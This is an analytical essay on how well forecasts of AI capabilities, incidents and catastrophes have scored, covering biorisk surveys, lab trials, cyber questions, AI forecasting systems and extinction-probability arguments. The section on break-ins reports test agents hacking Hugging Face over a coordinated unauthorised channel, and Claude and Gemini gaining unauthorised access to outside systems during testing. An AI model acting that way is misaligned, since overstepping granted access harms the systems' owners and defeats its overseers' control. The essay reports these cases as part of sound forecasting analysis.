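Prediction markets have a far larger scored record than any panel. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, and finds their prices highly calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

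A result like this can hide large errors about AI. Suppose 2% of the contracts priced at 20% concern AI, and half of those events happen. If the rest are perfectly calibrated, 20.6% of the events priced at 20% will happen, which is close to perfect calibration. But someone who used the markets only for AI would see events happen two and a half times as often as the prices implied. Detecting this requires scoring the AI questions separately, over many subjects and dates.

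Resolved individual AI questions can be just as misleading. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of this happening by July 2025. None of the problems was solved by then, so the forecast has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.00006. Someone who repeated the 0.8% forecast for every later half-year would have kept an excellent record until the second half of 2026, and then received a log penalty of 4.8.

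## Have forecasts of AI dangers ever been scored?

A few forecasts of AI dangers can now be scored, and they concern different stages between a capable AI system and a disaster. An AI system that can find weaknesses in computer networks has a *dangerous capability*. If it breaks into a hospital's servers, or someone uses it to do so, that is an *incident*. If the hospital then has to close and patients die, that is *harm*. Estimates of extinction risk concern harm on the largest scale. A capability may not lead to an incident, and an incident may not cause much harm, so a forecaster can judge one stage well and the next badly. Most of the scored forecasts concern capabilities, and fewer concern incidents. The only resolved forecasts of serious harm gave it a very low probability.

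### A virology test that AI passed early

The clearest miss comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached a particular capability.

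| What the experts assumed | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The institute also asked when AI would match the virologists. According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute then ran a test with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

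Only that date can be scored so far. The risk estimates are for 2028, and one year's outcome will hardly distinguish between them. The chance of no such epidemic is 99.7% on one estimate and 98.5% on the other, so a year without one would favour the lower risk estimate by a factor of only 1.01. It would take about 57 such years to favour it by a factor of two.

Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that o3's result should have raised the estimate to 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for forecasts for the same year. Their median was still 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, and some may have thought that AI companies' new safeguards offset the danger.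 Even so, the estimate did not show the fivefold increase that the first panel had said o3's result would justify.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The later survey's main purpose was to forecast the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) presents it as the largest public trial of its kind. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three of the most important tasks.

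| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages come to about five people in the internet group and four in the language model group. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that language models helped a little. But if the true success rate with language models had been 27%, about 21 people should have finished, so chance doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong.

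Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The test measures whether a model can answer difficult questions, but a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, recognise a useful answer and carry it out by hand. Most forecasters also overestimated the beginners who had only the internet, so part of the error had nothing to do with AI. Virologists overestimated them the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

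Ten of the 15 most accurate respondents were superforecasters, when about six would be expected if accuracy were unrelated to group. The difference between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts wasn't statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The superforecasters did well on this trial and badly on benchmarks, but people who generally expect less from AI would show the same pattern without being better or worse judges overall.

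Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, the forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7%. Yet in the original survey they had expected 27% of the language-model group to succeed and had put the risk at 0.3%. The two situations differ somewhat, since they had also expected more than 5% of the internet group to succeed. But together with the unchanged 0.3% after o3, this suggests people overstate how much a future finding would change their estimate.

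Knowing who forecast the trial well also does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 most accurate people had a median estimate of 0.18%, not far below the overall median.

### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

In its survey, AI Digest asked respondents, who mostly expected fast progress, whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of dangerous capabilities by the end of 2025. The ratings ran from low to critical and described a model before OpenAI added safeguards. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and outcomes.

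| Danger | Rating asked about | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. This isn't strong evidence of poor judgement. If the questions were independent and all three forecasts were exactly right, there would still be a 12% chance of three "yes" outcomes.

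The score also depends heavily on the weapons question. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to resolve the question as ambiguous because the new system tracked the danger differently. But Epoch AI counted it as a "yes" in a later table. Without that question, the average Brier score would be 0.141, which looks respectable.

OpenAI's ratings are an imperfect measure of danger because OpenAI defines the levels and decides when to test a model and what to report. It can also raise a rating as a precaution. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone make biological weapons. A "yes" can therefore mean only that OpenAI was unsure, in which case a forecaster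 who correctly judged that the model wasn't dangerous would lose points.

Some of the survey's respondents expected OpenAI to have the opposite incentive, to play down dangers that might bring scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this incentive, but that their main mistake was underestimating how much AI could help non-experts with weapons. The Active Site trial makes the second explanation less certain because it found no significant benefit for beginners. Epoch AI was referring to a newer model, GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's threshold concerned people with some basic training, so the explanation and the trial result could both be correct. OpenAI's rating isn't enough to show that they are, and it would take a trial of newer models with people who have that training.

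The cybersecurity outcome has better outside support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years' experience.

### Break-ins that came sooner than expected

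In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had acted in ways their creators didn't anticipate.

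Forecasters had expected something like it, but not so soon. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that someone would report, before 2033, an AI system independently gaining unauthorised access to another computer system. In May 2025, Metaculus opened a question on the date, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). The median forecast was July 2028 in July 2025 and November 2028 in November 2025, about three years away both times. Only 14 people had forecast by July and 16 by November.

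On a plain reading of the title, the Hugging Face break-in counts. It may not have been the first such case, because Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. In November the Metaculus forecasters had given a 25% chance that such a break-in would happen before April 2027. If they spread that chance evenly over the months, they gave about 13% to a break-in by the end of July 2026. A calibrated crowd should be surprised this much about one time in eight, so the miss is only mild evidence that they expected such a break-in too late. They missed in the same direction on the virology test.

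An earlier forecast from the same platform implied a much faster pace. In December 2024, 29 people answered Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) and gave a 5% chance that this would happen in the last three weeks of the year. It didn't happen. A 5% chance every three weeks amounts to a nearly 60% chance over a year, which doesn't fit the later forecast's median of three years away. Probably neither crowd had thought much about the rate, and people may also hesitate to go far below 5%.

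Forecasters may have predicted dates that were too late because they pictured one AI system trying to break out, rather than the huge number of attempts that testing involves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a single run would almost certainly pass without incident, but there is a 95% chance of at least one incident in 141,006 runs.

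A general warning can't be scored, although the institute's title suggests that experts foresaw these events. Even a dated prediction may be hard to score. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security within a year. According to State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, only an urgent session in response to a specific attack would count, not a scheduled debate. The State of AI Report later graded the prediction "Partial", which a yes-or-no score can't record.

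A forecast of the total number of incidents may be easier to check. *AI Incident Forecasting*, the winning entry in a forecasting hackathon, used a public database to predict that recorded AI incidents would rise six- to elevenfold in five years, or 43% to 62% a year. But the count also depends on how many incidents people notice and submit, so it could rise that fast without AI becoming more dangerous.

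### Disasters that haven't happened

Some resolved questions required actual damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The broadest was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), for which a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss could be enough. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required a death, $10 million of damage or an attack that stopped a large organisation from functioning, according to Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users about a far more damaging event.

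| Damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack | Deadline | Forecasters | Final forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state-backed attack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country | July 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |
| A death, $10 million of damage or a halted organisation | End of 2024 | 132 | 0.4% | No |
| An infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion | End of 2024 | 84 | 0.5% | No |

These forecasts have excellent Brier scores, but that means little for rare events. If the true chances had been five times as high as the forecasts, at 20%, 2% and 2.5%, there would still have been about a 76% chance that none of the events happened. The final forecasts were also easy, because little time remained for the events to happen.

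The RAND question shows that an AI incident can occur without causing the harm that forecasters were asked to predict. Its background section describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80–90% of the work. A similar campaign during the question period wouldn't have counted unless it disrupted something. A forecaster who correctly expected more AI-run espionage could still have lost points by giving the question a high probability.

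No forecast that gave a high probability to a large AI disaster has resolved yet, but some are open. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and they later raised it to 80%. On a version of the question with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the forecast rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40%. The later figures imply that if the smaller kind of disaster happens, there is a 50% chance that the larger kind does too. That seems high for a damage threshold 200 times as large, although far fewer people answered the second question.

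LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 16% by 2031, far below Metaculus' 80% before 2032. LEAP's much higher damage threshold may explain much of the gap, but its lower death threshold should narrow it.

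Cybercrime losses can be checked sooner because the FBI publishes a figure every year. It reported $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Both forecasts imply slower growth than in 2022–2025, which would bring losses to about $87 billion if it continued. For 2026, the forecasts are $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress, but nobody will know which one to score until 2030 because the scenarios depend on how far AI has progressed by then.

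## Does skill on short-run questions carry over to AI and to the long run?

Few forecasts of AI harm have resolved, so people often judge a risk estimate by the forecaster's record on other questions. Superforecasters predict elections and wars better than most people do. That record is a reason to trust their estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 over a stranger's only if their skill carries over from months to decades and from politics to AI.

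### From months to decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the Good Judgment Project, carried out the first large study of political forecasts. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the risk of war between states and the growth of emerging markets. Most of the questions resolved within a few years. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that experts were little more accurate in their own fields than experts from other fields were. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates, and they were less accurate about events further in the future.

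Some reviewers took Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* to show that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the format favored random guessing, because the questions were hard and offered only a few answers, all of them plausible. Collins thinks simple extrapolation is the fairer baseline, and the experts did poorly against it.

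The book offers no evidence about superforecasters, because nobody had identified any yet. They were identified later, in the intelligence community's tournaments, which asked mostly about events between a month and a year away. According to AI Impacts, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but the XPT asked about events up to 78 years away, and many of the answers were far below 10%. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

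Evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce because a proper experiment takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that most arguments for or against their accuracy rest on a few hand-picked anecdotes.

Tetlock collected some forecasts that took 25 years to resolve. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. One predicted no change. The other, a "base rate", gave every event a probability equal to how often such events later happened, which nobody could have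 known in advance.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The specialists beat the generalists and both baselines on nuclear weapons. Their skill score against the base rate was about 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25, so they kept much of their advantage. Specialists did no better than generalists on borders, and both groups' skill fell from about 0.36 to 0.12.

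The nuclear specialists were less alarmist than the generalists. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. This is the reverse of what one might expect if people who study a danger tend to exaggerate it, a suspicion that also applies to people who study AI risk.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only 15 specialists answered the nuclear questions, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so these three cases aren't fully independent. The significance test treated the answers as 126 separate questions, although each country appeared once for each horizon and most appeared in both years. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects, in a calm period of history, to give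 forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

They suggest that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the engineering behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a border change. A few facts might have been enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether its leaders felt that the country's existence was threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change their minds. People who forecast AI capabilities have some comparable facts, such as growth in computation, but people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to show which facts matter. Their task therefore looks more like the border questions, where specialists had no advantage.

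Long horizons also require some arithmetic that short ones don't. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% chance each year compounds to 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer, and that the nuclear specialists came closest to compounding the risk correctly. The XPT's superforecasters don't seem to have made this mistake. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 300 times as high by 2050 as by 2030, so they must have expected the yearly risk to rise.

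In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 11% within 25 years and the generalists' was 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But over the next 100 years the two groups' estimates were almost the same, at 40% and 42%. Knowing which group had forecast better therefore doesn't help anyone choose a long-run estimate. Readers of the XPT are in a similar position on AI, because it found no correlation between accuracy and risk estimates.

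### From politics to AI

A change of subject may reduce accuracy more than a modestly longer horizon does. In the AI tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, forecasters only narrowly beat chance and did worse than on the platform's other questions with numerical answers, despite prize money. But there was no strong evidence that they did worse when forecasting about two years ahead than when forecasting less than a year ahead. The AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

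Superforecasters also had trouble with AI. In the XPT, they were as accurate as the domain experts overall but less accurate on all four AI results. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people at the Forecasting Research Institute for why good forecasters keep underestimating AI.

The first possibility is that nothing is wrong with the forecasters. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a long list of underestimates between 2022 and 2026 could reflect one shared mistake about the pace of progress. Even excellent forecasters sometimes make mistakes, and if this explanation is right, they should do better in future.

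The other explanation is that they use the wrong method. Successful forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and adjust it slightly for what is different now. On most subjects this works better than reasoning from first principles and big ideas. AI may be an exception because one of its big ideas has been unusually good. This is *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computation and data.

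A made-up case shows how a base rate could mislead. Suppose AI has failed at some task in each of the past 20 years. One common rule for events that have never happened adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, of success next year. Now suppose the best AI system can already do versions of the task that are a quarter as long, and that this length doubles every six months. If that trend continues, AI will be able to do the whole task in a year. Both forecasts use history, but the 4.5% is based only on whether AI succeeded each year and ignores how close it has come. If the wrong-method explanation is correct, forecasters' mistake may be using the wrong history, rather than using history at all.

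The repeated underestimates are some evidence for the wrong-method explanation. Forecasters who had misjudged the pace only once, in 2022, could have corrected for it by 2025, yet LEAP's panellists' forecasts were still too low on several benchmarks. The shared-miss explanation therefore requires a second surprise, which could be the acceleration that began in 2024, since it was unclear in early 2025 whether it would last.

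Other evidence suggests that the method isn't faulty in general. The Metaculus review from 2021 found that forecasters had, if anything, expected too much progress in AI, so the underestimates are fairly recent. Superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture, and they did well on the trial of beginners in a laboratory. People who reasoned from trends in AI research also made mistakes. For example, the *AI 2027* scenario had coding benchmarks rising much faster than they did. At most, base rates seem to work badly for certain questions about AI capabilities, which doesn't mean that superforecasters can't forecast AI.

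### A test with software

AI forecasting systems can help show whether skill carries over, because they have recently become good at ordinary forecasting questions. The company Cassi AI, for example, built a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

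In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over language models on ForecastBench. By July 2026 the lead had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was at the top, and it and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and around 0.15 for the others). The institute says the results fit parity better than a victory for AI.

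Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters' forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated those forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and updating. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that many questions can be settled from sports or climate records and require little judgement about unusual events.

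The most serious objection to AI systems' scores on ForecastBench is that the systems may be copying market prices. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and participants see a recent market price for each of these. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the price raises scores. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

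Dominus compared 527 entries with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. After correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus accepts these without correction because other people had already singled out both entries. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had come top on largely the same questions, so its p-value overstates the evidence that it beat the market. The superforecasters' result has its own weakness, because only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

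Metaculus ran a fairer comparison in early 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters and ten of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus scored each question as

100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

using the probabilities that the teams gave to what happened. The AI team averaged −1.25, compared with −20 in the second quarter of 2025. In other words, the professionals had typically given the outcome about 22% more probability than the AI team did, and this advantage shrank to about 1%. The remaining gap isn't statistically significant. Good Judgment's reply mentions that Metaculus' professionals had led "by a large margin", but that describes the earlier rounds much better than this one.

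On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI winning that contest at 15%. Here too forecasters had expected AI to take longer, though a 15% event is not a great surprise.

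The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a good deal, and the Hindustan Times notes that its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches but still concludes that AI systems are now close to human performance. The Metaculus comparison supports this for questions that resolve within a few months. The Cup's questions all resolve within about four months, so its results can't show how well AI systems forecast over several years. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, thinks humans are still better at this, but nobody has tested it rigorously.

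### AI systems that underestimate AI

AI forecasting systems seem to underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters do. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human forecasters and AI systems have both done so every year. One example is the 5% chance they gave to AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. The report gives no scores for individual systems, so the size of the error is unclear. But if it is right, neither group's skill on ordinary questions carried over to questions about AI.

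The systems have learned from human forecasters, so this isn't independent confirmation. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own test systems that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. A system that follows this advice will tend to make the same mistakes about AI as a person who follows it. The underestimates therefore fit the wrong-method explanation, but they fit the shared-miss explanation equally well, because humans and AI systems were forecasting the same few years.

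Developers can rerun an AI system on old questions with new instructions, which is impossible with a person. A better score on the rerun doesn't show that the new method is sound, because almost any instruction to expect faster progress would have improved forecasts for 2022–2026, even if it was a lucky guess. Information about the outcome can also leak into such tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt claims of superhuman accuracy based on them. In answer to a question from Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the institute said that a system told to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress raises all its AI estimates without really working out what those views imply.

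In a test about a year earlier, the institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Many questions about AI risk have this form, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2030. The researchers thought the systems had improved since then but were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

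The failures on AI also give people an excuse to ignore forecasts they dislike. The Astral Codex Ten blogger asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look". The past underestimates are weak evidence for his view, because they concerned what AI could do, while a treaty depends on what governments do, which superforecasters have a good record of predicting.

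### What the next few years could show

If the underestimates came from a single error that forecasters shared, forecasts made now, when the faster pace is known, should be too high about as often as too low, though most errors within a single year would still be in the same direction. If the method is at fault, superforecasters and AI systems will mostly continue to guess too low. They should be furthest off on things AI has never done before and more accurate on benchmarks with a long, steady record.

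A few years of steady progress would help separate these explanations. Forecasters who had only misjudged the pace would become accurate, while those who used the wrong kind of history would still be too low. A sharp change in pace wouldn't help much, because if progress slowed, people with low forecasts would look good whatever their method, just as people with high forecasts did when it sped up.

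It will take time to tell whether superforecasters' past errors were one shared miss or came from a wrong method. Suppose their chance of being too low overall in a given year is 50% if the errors were a shared miss and 80% if the method is wrong. One more year of underestimates would then favour the wrong-method explanation by a factor of only 1.6, and three in a row by a factor of about four. A year without an underestimate would favour the shared-miss explanation by a factor of 2.5. LEAP is due to run until 2028, so it should provide about three more years of results, and asking about more benchmarks each year would add little.

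Even with a clear answer, we would know more about when advanced AI will arrive than about what effects it will have. The XPT's superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about the effects.

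## Can any track record test a probability of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed argument that no track record can test a probability of extinction, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability: counting similar past events, deducing the number from a theory they both accept, or offering a personal judgement backed by a good track record. They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

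### Nothing to count

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of past cases, or *reference class*, might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Forecasters have more room for choice in politics. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro, Tetlock pointed out that one could treat its exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own base rate.

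People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as base rates for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are a little too dismissive of animal extinctions, because the fate of large mammals when humans arrived does show what a more capable species can do to others. But using those extinctions as a base rate assumes that AI would compete with us as a species does, which is much of what the sceptics dispute.

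Humanity's survival so far is no better as a guide. Our species has lasted roughly 300,000 years. Adding one imaginary year of extinction and one of survival to that record gives about a 1 in 300,000 chance of extinction next year, or 0.02% by 2100. But none of those years included advanced AI, and people can only observe a history in which humanity survived.

Even thousands of past cases may not help if the event is far larger than any of them. The blogger titotal shows this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* with data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so attacks become rarer by the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years.

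titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data span three orders of magnitude (from one death to about a thousand, say), and the extrapolation adds another seven. The slope of the line also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, those two slopes give answers that differ by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion. Deaths caused by AI are far fewer, so a similar line for AI would be even less reliable, and it would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people worry about.

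### Nothing to deduce from

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception, asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Even here, titotal notes, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

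AI has no theory equivalent to the one for asteroids. Some models of AI progress, such as Cotra's biological anchors, start from the computing power of the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids. These models also estimate only when advanced AI will arrive, not whether people will lose control of it. Carlsmith's chain of probabilities does cover loss of control, but he had to judge each probability himself.

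Multiplying estimated probabilities can give badly wrong results. titotal cites Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage may be stronger than he looked. If passing the first stage had raised Trump's chance at each later one to 80%, the product would have been 16%. Carlsmith correctly estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, but people find such conditional judgements hard.

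Anyone who gives a very low estimate also has to allow for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.05%, 500 times the model's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% and the 5%, neither of which can be derived from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who make this allowance, as careful ones should, end up reporting a guess.

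### F and G

A guess can still deserve trust if the person has guessed well before. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against this is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability, which is a very generous assumption. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that.

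F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

This is because the two forecasters' methods differ only for events less likely than G's minimum, ε = 0.01, and these are a fraction ε of the total. On an event with true probability p below ε, F's expected Brier score is better than G's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all the questions, this advantage is ε³/3, about a third of a millionth. F's average advantage on the log score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

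Luck affects the scores far more than this. A single score has a variance of very roughly 0.1 under either rule, so the noise in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N). For the noise to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. (Including the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out makes these about two billion and two trillion.)

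### The same questions

Most of that noise comes from F and G answering different questions, since one of them may get a luckier set. If both answer the same questions, their forecasts and scores are identical on 99% of them, so luck on those questions cancels out.

What matters then is the variance of the gap between their scores. On an event with probability p below ε, the gap in Brier scores takes one of two values, depending on whether the event happens, and these values are 2(ε − p) apart. Its variance is therefore 4p(1 − p)(ε − p)², which averages about ε⁴/3 over all the questions. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average gap has to be 1.645 times its standard error, which gives

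N = 1.645² × (variance of the gap) ÷ (average gap)².

For the Brier score, N is 2.7 × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)², or about 8.1/ε². For the log score, the variance of the gap is about ε²/4, and N is 10.8/ε².

| Questions needed to tell F from G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |

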